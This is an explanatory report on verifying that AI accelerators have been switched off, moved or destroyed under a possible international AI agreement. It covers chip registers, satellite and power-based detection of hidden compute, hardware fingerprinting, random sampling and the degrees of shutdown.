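# Verifying that AI accelerators have been switched off, moved or destroyed

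## What inspectors would have to confirm, and why

AI accelerators are the specialized computing boards that companies use to train and run large AI models. An international agreement to limit or pause AI development could require a state to switch some of them off, move them to permitted work, or destroy them. Verification means checking that the state has done so. No such agreement is in force, so the methods exist only as proposals, small pilots and techniques borrowed from older arms control.

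Suppose a state announces that it has switched off, moved or destroyed 100,000 of its accelerators. Photographs of a dark hall would do little to convince a rival. The rival would want to know that there were 100,000 accelerators to begin with, that the ones now off are the same ones, that they will stay off, and that the state is not running another 30,000 somewhere else.

### The hardware

An accelerator is a circuit board or package that combines a chip built for AI computation with its own fast memory. The usual example is NVIDIA's H100, which dates from 2022 and is small enough for one person to carry. Accelerators sit in servers, which are complete computers with ordinary processors, storage and network connections. A typical H100 server holds eight. Servers slide into racks, which are cabinets about two meters tall, and in some newer designs the whole rack works as a single machine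 with 72 accelerators. A cluster is a group of servers on a network fast enough for them to share one job, such as training a model. A data center is the building that houses one or more clusters, along with their power supply and cooling plant.

A site with 100,000 H100s, at eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so at full load the accelerators use about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. A site that large is hard to hide, but technicians can remove boards from the servers without any change visible from outside, and a truckload of accelerators is easy to hide.

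### Why limits on AI turn into limits on hardware

Inspectors can count hardware, but they would struggle to track trained models, which are files that anyone with access can copy, or algorithms, which people can memorize. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier development needs thousands of them. The supply chain is also concentrated, which makes new chips easier to track.

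Their draft sets its limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that make up training. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Since nobody can see FLOP from outside, the draft also limits hardware, allowing no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

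An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, and it lets negotiators add up different products. NVIDIA's later B200 performs roughly two and a quarter times as many 16-bit operations per second, so 100,000 H100-equivalents could mean 100,000 H100s or about 44,000 B200s. A treaty would have to specify the conversion formula, because one chip's advantage over another in 16-bit arithmetic may differ from its advantage in other number formats or in memory. Inspectors would then need the number of boards, to check their count against, and the capacity, to work out how much computing power a missing board represents.

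An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. The illustrative calculation below uses those assumptions to show how long accelerators outside the limit would need to reach the draft's prohibited threshold. The last column instead uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Scher and colleagues' figure for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025.

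| H100-equivalents outside the limit | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 28 hours |

A state that secretly kept 1,000 of its 100,000 accelerators could therefore finish a prohibited run in about a month, provided it could network them properly. Keeping 16 would hardly matter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months, so a single run on 1,000 chips falls at or below the bottom of its range.

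The table will also go out of date. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms and data make a model trained with a given number of FLOP more capable each year, so a leak that is tolerable at signing may not be tolerable later. They propose restricting some AI research as well. Inspectors can confirm that accelerators are off, but deciding whether enough of them are off is a separate judgment. Baker and colleagues caution more broadly that even a perfectly verified technical rule may not address the danger that led states to adopt it.

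### Three claims with the same parts

Idled accelerators stay in place or go into storage and compute nothing. Relocated accelerators go to another site, where they do only permitted work, such as running existing models for customers. Destroyed accelerators can never compute again, and neither can parts salvaged from them.

Whether a state claims to have switched off, moved or destroyed its accelerators, the inspector needs a baseline, which is an agreed record of how many there were and which ones they were before the change. Without one, the host could shred 100,000 broken or obsolete boards and keep the good ones. The inspector then has to observe the change itself, such as the power being shut off, crates leaving one hall and arriving at another, or boards going into a shredder. After that, the inspector needs ongoing assurance that the host does not reverse the change or offset it elsewhere.

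Offsetting is easy to overlook because it can leave every declared fact true. A state that owns 130,000 accelerators might declare only 100,000. Inspectors could correctly count the 100,000, confirm that they are off and seal the doors, yet the remaining 30,000 could still perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day. Baker and colleagues address this problem by separating the task of checking that declared computing is compliant from the task of checking that no undeclared computing exists. The second task covers unexplained use of known data centers as well as hidden data centers and scattered collections of chips. Inspectors in a declared hall can't determine by themselves whether hidden sites exist, which is one reason the paper discusses whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence at such length.

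The three claims differ most in how quickly a host could reverse what it did, though the times given here are rough estimates. Idling is the fastest to undo. If the servers stay cabled and the host controls the switch, restarting could take minutes or hours, while removing parts or storing boards under seal might extend this to days or weeks. Relocation comes next, since trucking accelerators back and reinstalling them takes weeks, but this ranking assumes that someone is monitoring the new site. A relocated accelerator already has power, cooling and a network, so if nobody checks its work, the host could load a prohibited job faster than it could restart an idle hall. Destruction takes the longest to get around because the host can't repair a properly shredded chip. It must buy or make a replacement, which could take months or years depending on its access to chip factories.

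Idling the chips is the easiest option to reverse and the cheapest for the host. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion. A host that idles them still owns them if the agreement collapses, though they lose value as newer chips appear. Destroying them gives the host's rival much stronger assurance, but the host can't bring them back into use.

### Host, inspector and the two kinds of error

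The host is the state or company whose facility is being inspected, and the inspector acts for another state or an international body. The host knows whether its declaration is true, but the inspector knows only what the host lets them see and what intelligence agencies supply. The host also has legitimate secrets in the same building, including trained models, customers' data and code. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to chips at first, and they concede that verification risks leaking sensitive information. Baker and colleagues add that unrestrained verification could hinder innovation and centralize power.

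An inspector with partial information can miss a real violation or report one that didn't happen. If the inspector misses a real one, the compliant side keeps restraining itself while its rival moves ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Based on the table, even 1,000 hidden accelerators could complete several runs at the threshold in that time. Fear of this outcome can also make an agreement fail before anyone cheats, since states may refuse to limit themselves if they can't trust others to do the same.

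False alarms do damage too. Accelerators fail, technicians swap them, and people misread serial numbers. If one record in a thousand has an innocent error, an honest host with 100,000 accelerators will show 100 discrepancies. If inspectors treat each one as a violation, they will falsely accuse the host 100 times, giving it a reason to restrict access or leave the agreement. If they dismiss them all, a cheating host will learn that it can pass off 100 missing accelerators as clerical errors. Tightening the standard reduces missed violations but increases false alarms, unless inspectors can collect better evidence. An agreement therefore needs a procedure for investigating discrepancies before anyone makes an accusation.

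A refusal to cooperate is different from a discrepancy. Baker and colleagues note that states could presume a violation when a host refuses, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or could write into the agreement that refusal is itself a violation.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

Interest in slowing AI development grew sharply during 2026, much of it from AI companies themselves. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but did not yet ask any company to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).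 Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, and that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

The companies went further on September 12, when the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Their firm commitments were narrower than the headlines suggested. Anthropic promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to its work, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow (ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Neither promise involves switching off any hardware. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training. He put coordination with authoritarian governments last in a three-step plan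 and warned that compliance would be difficult to verify. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, but he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Governments were less receptive at first. According to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering", and President Trump indicated that he was not interested. Singer thought China's position might change as Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

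The US and China nonetheless agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, negotiators proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). They also created a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An incident channel lets one government warn the other, but it doesn't oblige either to declare its accelerators or admit inspectors.

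Proposals differ in what they would do with the hardware. The MIRI draft would bring accelerators into monitored facilities, count them in a register and require some to be powered off. The AI 2040 plan includes moving accelerators to sites where they could do only permitted work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed destroying chips. Baker and colleagues leave the choice of rule open and describe six layers of checking, from security features inside chips to intelligence work. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), which has both Chinese and Western contributors, Shih, Song and colleagues sort the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

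Much of the engineering is for accelerators that keep running. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims that the field might make checkable, such as that certain hardware runs only finished models. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on one rack of NVIDIA H200s, while the startup Lucid Computing operates a testbed that a government-funded team tries to defeat. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, judged on December 1 that such tools were not ready to deploy. On that view, governments that agreed to pause training now would probably have to close data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed closed. Better tools would let the data centers restart later.

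## Counting and identifying accelerators before anything changes

Because a cut applies only to declared accelerators, an incomplete baseline leaves a state with more computing power than the agreement intends, however carefully inspectors watch the cut itself. Let h be the share of its true stock that a state leaves undeclared, and c the share of the declared stock that it gives up. The share of the true stock that remains, r, is then:

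r = h + (1 − h)(1 − c)

If a state has one million accelerators and hides 50,000 of them, h is 5 percent. A 90 percent cut in the declared 950,000 leaves 95,000. With the hidden 50,000, the state keeps 145,000, or 14.5 percent of its true stock, where the other side expected 10 percent. A 50 percent cut would leave 52.5 percent instead of 50 percent.

| Undeclared share (h) | Left after a 50% cut | Left after a 90% cut | Left after a 99% cut |
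|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 55% | 19% | 10.9% |
| 33% | 67% | 40% | 34% |

The same 5 percent matters far more in a deep cut. It leaves the cheating state with 5 percent more than the agreed amount after a 50 percent cut, 45 percent more after a 90 percent cut, and about six times the agreed amount after a 99 percent cut. In the 90 percent case, inspectors never see roughly a third of the surviving accelerators. Negotiators could allow for this by demanding a 94.7 percent cut in the declared stock, which would bring the cheating state's true remainder down to 10 percent. But a state that had declared everything would be left with only 5.3 percent.

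The shares have to be measured by computing capacity. Suppose a state declares its H100s and hides B200s, which are about two and a quarter times as fast. If the B200s are 5 percent of the state's accelerators by number, they are almost 11 percent by capacity.

### The register in the MIRI draft

In the MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, the baseline is a register. Each state would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find its larger clusters, gather them into declared facilities and send the register to an international technical body. For each cluster, the state would list the location, the type and number of accelerators, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available", and the interconnects that let the accelerators work together. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Broken and surplus accelerators would stay on the register and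 count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a host couldn't explain a missing board by saying it had failed.

The duty covers any group of accelerators with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or with more memory than 16 H100s carry. Accelerators count as a group if they are in the same place, if links totaling more than 25 gigabits per second connect their servers, or if they work together over a network. Two ordinary eight-accelerator servers in one building fall just outside the rule, and adding a third brings them all under it.

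Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s partly to fit the draft's limits on training. They assume 50 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Sixteen H100s would then reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in 7.3 days. They would reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, or in five years with 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization. A lower threshold would leave less room for cheating, but the authorities would have to find smaller groups of accelerators, and Scher and colleagues already expect the search to become difficult below about 100.

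The draft's own timetable suggests that 120 days is too short. Under the schedule in an appendix, the authorities would be monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to reach clusters between 16 and 100. Starting with the largest makes sense because a few big sites hold most of the capacity, and personnel would go to those sites on the first day to stop anyone from removing accelerators before the count. Smaller operators would have more time to break the rules. On the draft's assumptions, 100 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 117 days, just before the deadline for declaring them.

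The 90-day updates have a similar weakness. According to *Data Insights*, a series from the research organization Epoch AI, the world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, or about 27 percent every 90 days. Unless inspectors also follow new accelerators from the factory, as the draft would require, a register could be missing about a fifth of capacity by the next update.

Groups of 16 or fewer accelerators are not registered, so a thousand separate pairs of servers would hold 16,000 unregistered H100s. The draft forbids states from splitting up clusters to escape the rule, but someone would still have to estimate the number of these unregistered accelerators and, for a national cut, include it in h.

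### What outsiders can estimate

A rival would want its own figure to compare with the register. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which starts from chipmakers' revenue and divides the accelerators among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. The method leaves out unsold inventory. It also counts accelerators before they are in use, because a chipmaker books revenue when it delivers to a server assembler, and weeks or months may pass before the accelerators run anywhere. The ownership data do not show which country the hardware is in, but in October 2026 Epoch began publishing estimates of location based on customs records. These estimates, reported in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, place 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including what China makes itself.

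In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) used Epoch's data to estimate how much hardware might be untracked. They could match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million accelerators to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. That ceiling is very high, since a million H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 42 minutes. They call the 20.2 million "chips", but Epoch's own total of about that size is in H100-equivalents, so the figures probably measure computing capacity rather than the number of physical chips.

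Knowing who owns an accelerator doesn't tell inspectors where it is. Epoch had identified the facilities holding only 15 percent of the 20.2 million.

The American stock is easier to count than China's. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so the records of five companies would supply much of a US baseline. Smuggling is part of what makes China's stock harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected, and Epoch's model uses a range of 10 to 80 percent.

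Smuggled accelerators could still be declared, since the Chinese government could order their owners to report them. If no owners did, h would be about 33 percent, and a 90 percent cut in declared computing power would leave China with 40 percent of its total. This could happen even if the government acted in good faith, because owners might not report their accelerators in order to protect their suppliers.

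Comparing records from both ends of a sale can expose missing hardware. Epoch AI quotes press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA accelerators, while NVIDIA cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such discrepancies don't prove where the hardware went, but they give inspectors a specific shipment or company to ask about.

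Analysts also disagree about how many accelerators Huawei, China's leading maker, produces. The Hudson Institute cites a range for 2026 of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents (the B300 is a recent NVIDIA accelerator). Estimates depend largely on which input limits production. The research firm SemiAnalysis looks at China's capacity to process silicon wafers and calculates that Huawei could make tens of millions of processor dies a year if it got all of the advanced capacity. Epoch AI looks instead at high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with the processor. NVIDIA has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026, which implies a far lower output for Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations is also skeptical, arguing that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as NVIDIA.

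The memory argument seems the better guide to how many finished accelerators exist today, because a die is of little use for AI without memory. But a register of working clusters could miss a warehouse of dies without memory, which could later become undeclared stock. The number of older imports is also uncertain. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, NVIDIA sold its A100 around the world before export controls began, and analysts can only roughly estimate how many went to China.

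Greenblatt, who proposed that the US and China each destroy a fraction of their accelerators, was more optimistic. He thought each country's intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other's total to within 5 percent. He argued that neither country was likely to actively hide its hardware until quite late, so ordinary business records would exist, and that governments could help by proving their own numbers during negotiations. One person replied that two estimates of Huawei's 2025 production differed by 50 percent, and doubted that intelligence agencies would do better than independent researchers within the next few years. Each country might also reasonably distrust documents written by the other's chipmakers, especially if negotiators had little time.

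Based on public evidence, a 5 percent margin looks achievable for the United States but doubtful for China. One mistake can use up that margin, even in a good estimate. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in how it subtracted Oracle's accelerators, which had inflated the world total by about one million H100-equivalents, or around 5 percent.

A 5 percent margin can also let the host hide almost 10 percent, if the rival's estimate is 5 percent too low and the rival accepts any declaration within 5 percent of that estimate. A 50 percent cut would then leave 55 percent, which the rival might tolerate, but a 90 percent cut would leave 19 percent, nearly twice the agreed amount. Greenblatt claimed only that this accuracy would be enough for a minimal version of the deal, which seems right for a modest cut.

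### Hidden sites

Overhead imagery can reveal large undeclared data centers but not small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten put the boundary at about 10 megawatts, the power needed for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They rely on a single study, in which a satellite-image classifier recognized every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

Much of the difference comes from cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s could fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs large chillers or cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. With 1,000 H100s, the host can use the kind of air-cooled chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets. With 100, everything fits inside a 12-meter shipping container, and the cooling units look like ordinary commercial air conditioning.

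Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. Only several hundred to about 1,300 known data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, so inspectors could investigate each one, along with the cryptocurrency mines and factories that have similar loads. But a site with 100 H100s draws about 0.1 megawatts, as do many ordinary businesses.

Those limits assume that the host isn't trying to hide anything. If it is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites than published research suggests, but they would have to detect much smaller ones to offer much reassurance, since even 1,000 H100s can finish a prohibited run in about a month.

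Finding a site also doesn't show how many accelerators are in it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The H100-equivalent figure depends on the site using Huawei's accelerators. The same power could run about 170,000 actual H100s, at about a kilowatt each including their share of the server.

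Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend focusing verification on the accelerators and their supply chain. They add that improvements in distributed training may let several small data centers work as one large one, so a host might not need a conspicuous site. Few companies can make the most advanced accelerators, and an inspector who knows how many left the factories can ask the host to account for each one.

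### Identifying one accelerator

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the accelerators inside a declared data center and install cameras to show that none leave. Inspectors also need to confirm that the accelerators they count are real and be able to recognize the same ones months later. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, points out that on-site work of this kind is effective but costly. Video inspections are cheaper, but a host can stage them or generate the footage with AI.

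Inspectors can start by comparing the serial number on each board with the register, the maker's sales records and the host's invoices. This catches honest mistakes and careless cheating, but a matching number proves only that an object carries that label. US prosecutors alleged in March 2026 that smugglers had staged thousands of non-working replica servers for a manufacturer's audit and put serial-number stickers on some of them before a government inspection, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. A serial number read electronically is harder to fake than a sticker, but the host controls the server that reports it. If inspectors also distrust the maker, checking its sales records adds little, because the maker could have issued duplicate numbers or left some boards out of the records.

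A cryptographic device key gives stronger evidence. The maker puts a secret number, the private key, inside the chip and publishes a matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The random number changes every time, so replaying an old signature won't work.

The signature shows that something holding the private key answered. A well-equipped host might extract the key and put it in a fake. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem when chips use keys to report their location. The host could also leave a dummy in the rack and forward the question to the real accelerator at a secret site. Inspectors can prevent forwarding by disconnecting the server from every network before they ask. A dishonest manufacturer is harder to deal with, because it could keep copies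 of the private keys or certify keys for accelerators that don't exist.

Inspectors can use physical fingerprints to identify an accelerator without relying on the maker's honesty. Manufacturing leaves tiny random differences in every board and chip, such as the pattern of fibers in the circuit board or the exact timing of signals in the silicon. Inspectors would measure these with their own instruments at the baseline and again before the accelerator is moved or destroyed. A match shows that the object is the same one, but not that it was a working accelerator at the baseline. Inspectors also have to fingerprint the processor and memory, because if they fingerprint only the circuit board, the host could replace those parts with worthless ones and present the same board. Before relying on the method, negotiators would need trials to show how often two different boards match by mistake, and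 how often a board no longer matches its own baseline after a year of heat and handling.

Inspectors can check that an accelerator is genuine by making it compute. They can't do this with nuclear warheads, so they must compare a warhead with a reference or measure a few agreed properties. They might ask an accelerator to multiply a thousand pairs of 16,384 × 16,384 matrices filled with new random numbers, which takes about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations. An H100 needs at least nine seconds at its peak 16-bit speed, and NVIDIA's older A100 needs at least 28. An ordinary laptop can check a sample of the answers, because checking a matrix product takes far less computation than producing one. Inspectors could also fill the memory with random data and read it back, which would expose a board with too little memory.

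A pass shows that the hardware could do the work when tested, provided it had no outside help. It doesn't show which accelerator did the work, so the host could present the same working board twice unless inspectors marked or fingerprinted it. A slow result is harder to interpret because the board might be an older model or overheating, or the host or maker might have limited its speed to make the stock look less powerful than it is.

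The best baseline would therefore combine the methods in one session. While a board is passing the performance test with its network disconnected, inspectors would check its key and record its serial number, then fingerprint it before it leaves their sight. Later they could rely mostly on the fingerprint, which they can check even if the accelerator has no power.

### How many to check

Testing 100,000 accelerators this thoroughly would take a long time, but inspectors can test a random sample. If a fraction f of the declared accelerators are substitutes, the chance that n random checks all miss them is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one, inspectors need to bring that down to 5 percent, which gives:

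n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

This is close to 3 divided by f. The table shows the results for 100,000 declared H100s, assuming the host is running the real accelerators somewhere else.

| Share false | Real accelerators diverted | Time for them to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Items to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 29 days | about 298 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 months | about 2,994 |
| 0.016% | 16 | 5 years | about 18,700 |

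If each check took half an hour and ten teams worked at once around the clock, 298 checks would take 15 hours and 2,994 would take about six days. Detecting a diversion of only 16 accelerators would take more than five weeks, which hardly seems worthwhile because 16 accelerators can do so little. The size of the stock barely affects the number of checks needed. Inspectors need about 298 checks to detect a 1 percent substitution whether the host has 50,000 accelerators or a million, although 1 percent of a million is 10,000 accelerators.

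The calculation assumes that inspectors choose at random from the whole declared stock, that the host can't swap anything after learning which items they picked, and that the checks never miss a fake. If the checks catch only 90 percent of fakes, inspectors need about 331 checks instead of 298.

Choosing boards for convenience can reduce the chance of detecting fakes more than using an imperfect test does. Inspectors could test 296 boards by opening 37 servers and testing all eight boards in each. But if the host fills whole servers with fakes, those 296 tests amount to only 37 independent draws, and the chance of finding a 1 percent substitution drops from 95 percent to 31 percent. Testing one board in each of 298 servers brings it back to 95 percent.

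Inspectors will also find boards that no longer work. If 1 percent of an honest host's accelerators have failed, a sample of 298 will include about three, and a dead H100 fails a performance test just as a replica does. The agreement could require the host to declare failures before the sample is drawn. Inspectors could then sample the declared failures separately and X-ray them for the right processor and memory. If a board fails the test and the host had not declared it, it could go into a sealed container until both sides have examined it. If the host lists 1,000 dead boards and many of those sampled are empty shells, the inspectors have found a problem that testing only the working boards would have missed.

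## Confirming that accelerators are switched off and stay off

Article VII of the MIRI draft treaty requires the host to power off accelerators whose activity inspectors cannot reliably check. It also requires continual verification that they are not operating, either by inspectors or by other methods that the treaty's technical body approves. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as a dependable last resort, because an operator can cut power to every accelerator in a facility from a single point.

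Shutdown also simplifies the inspectors' job. Scher and Thiergart think that the inspections and cameras they propose could start immediately. They expect that working out what an accelerator is doing from its power use will be much harder if a state is trying to mislead inspectors. After a shutdown, inspectors only need to tell whether any accelerators are running. This still takes care, because "off" can mean several things and a data center with no working accelerators still uses electricity.

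### Five degrees of "off"

A host could call its accelerators "off" when they are in any of the five states below. The restart times are rough estimates for a site with 100,000 H100s.

| State | Restart time | What inspectors can see | Cost to the host, besides lost computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jobs running | Seconds to minutes | Software logs; about 1.9 kW per eight-H100 server | About a fifth of the servers' full-load electricity |
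| Servers on standby | Minutes | Fans stopped; a small load from each server's remote-control chip | Very little |
| Breakers open | Minutes to hours | No current past the breaker; locks and seals on the handles | Some hardware failures on restart |
| Feeds physically disconnected | Hours to days | A visible gap in the cables or metal bars that carry the power | Electricians' time, once to disconnect and again to reconnect |
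| Parts removed and stored under seal | Hours for a few servers, a week or more for the site | Empty slots; counted parts in sealed containers | Labor, storage and breakage |

In the first state, the servers are on but have no work. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports that an eight-H100 server drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle and 8.43 kilowatts in a stress test. The manufacturer rates it at 10.2 kilowatts. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single H100 drew 72.5 watts when idle and 668 watts under stress, so the eight accelerators probably account for less than a third of the server's idle power.

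On those figures, the site's 12,500 servers would draw about 105 megawatts at full load and 23 megawatts when idle. Suppose meter errors and uncertainty about normal idling leave 5 percent of the idle power, or almost 1.2 megawatts, in doubt. A server at full load draws only 6.6 kilowatts more than an idle one, so 1.2 megawatts could bring about 1,400 idle H100s to full load. They would reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight days on the MIRI draft's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization.

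Measuring each accelerator's power separately wouldn't reliably show whether it is working. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, monitored 756 accelerators of six types for a month. They found that an idle accelerator with a program loaded draws far more power than one with no program loaded. One L40S, for example, used about 110 watts while its program waited and 35 watts after the program ended. In a separate test, power was still elevated after 34 minutes of inactivity. An honest host that stops its jobs but leaves models loaded could therefore appear to be cheating.

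An accelerator can also do heavy work while drawing much less than its rated power. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) ran NVIDIA's B300 at its fastest settings on several image-recognition models. It drew 95 percent of its 1,100-watt rating on one model and only 36 percent on another. High power doesn't prove that an accelerator is doing useful work either. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data center where engineers keep power demand steady by filling pauses in training with dummy calculations that draw up to 800 watts per accelerator.

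Putting servers on standby removes most of this ambiguity, but the host can still start them over a network without anyone entering the hall, so a camera there might show nothing until the fans began to turn. Opening the breakers, the switches that cut power to a circuit, is better if the host can close them only by hand. Some breakers have motors for remote operation, so inspectors would need to disconnect the motors and lock the handles. If the feeds are physically disconnected, the host has to send in electricians with tools to restore power, and cameras can record them.

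Those extra hours matter because 100,000 H100s, once restarted, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three to seven hours, depending on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with international service. An inspection team that set out at the moment of restart could therefore arrive after the run had finished. A run 100 times larger would take between 12 days and a month, so the team would have a better chance of interrupting it.

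Removing parts gives more warning, but the host could restart some accelerators long before it restored the whole site. If two technicians need two hours to refit and test the boards in one server, 100 pairs working around the clock would take about ten days to restore all 12,500 servers. But they could have the first 1,000 accelerators running in about four hours. Storing the parts in another city would add travel time, and inspectors could notice the truck convoy bringing them back. The host would also have to remove parts that it can't easily buy again. Power supplies are easy to remove but also easy to buy, so removing the accelerator boards is safer.

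### What 200 kilowatts could run

Suppose a site used 100 megawatts before the shutdown and now uses 2 megawatts for lighting, fire protection, security, humidity control and some storage and network equipment. Inspectors can account for 90 percent of the 2 megawatts. The other 10 percent, 200 kilowatts, is only 0.2 percent of what the site used before and might easily come from a faulty meter or an old air conditioner.

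That load could also be about 200 H100s drawing roughly a kilowatt each. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, 16 H100s need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so 200 would need about 58 days. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization, they would need about 145 days. Either way, the host could finish a prohibited run during a shutdown that looked 99.8 percent complete.

Newer hardware could reach the threshold sooner. The Meta site that Ardestani and colleagues describe has racks of 36 GB200s, and Meta budgets 49.6 kilowatts for each rack. They estimate that one GB200 does as much training work as 2.4 H100s. If we ignore the power for the network between racks, four racks would fit into 200 kilowatts. They would provide about 346 H100-equivalents, which could reach the threshold in a little over a month.

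The host could also run more accelerators on the same electricity by limiting the power of each one. Meta projected that cutting a GB200's limit from 1,200 to 900 watts would save 25 percent of its power and reduce its performance by only 12 percent. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports that an H100 can still move data to and from its memory at full speed when capped at 200 watts. If the rest of each server used 1.3 kilowatts, roughly what it uses at idle, 200 kilowatts could support about 550 capped H100s. They would be slow at training, which depends heavily on arithmetic, but could run an existing model quite well, because memory speed is often the limit there. Assuming one kilowatt per H100 is therefore reasonable for estimating hidden training but can underestimate other work.

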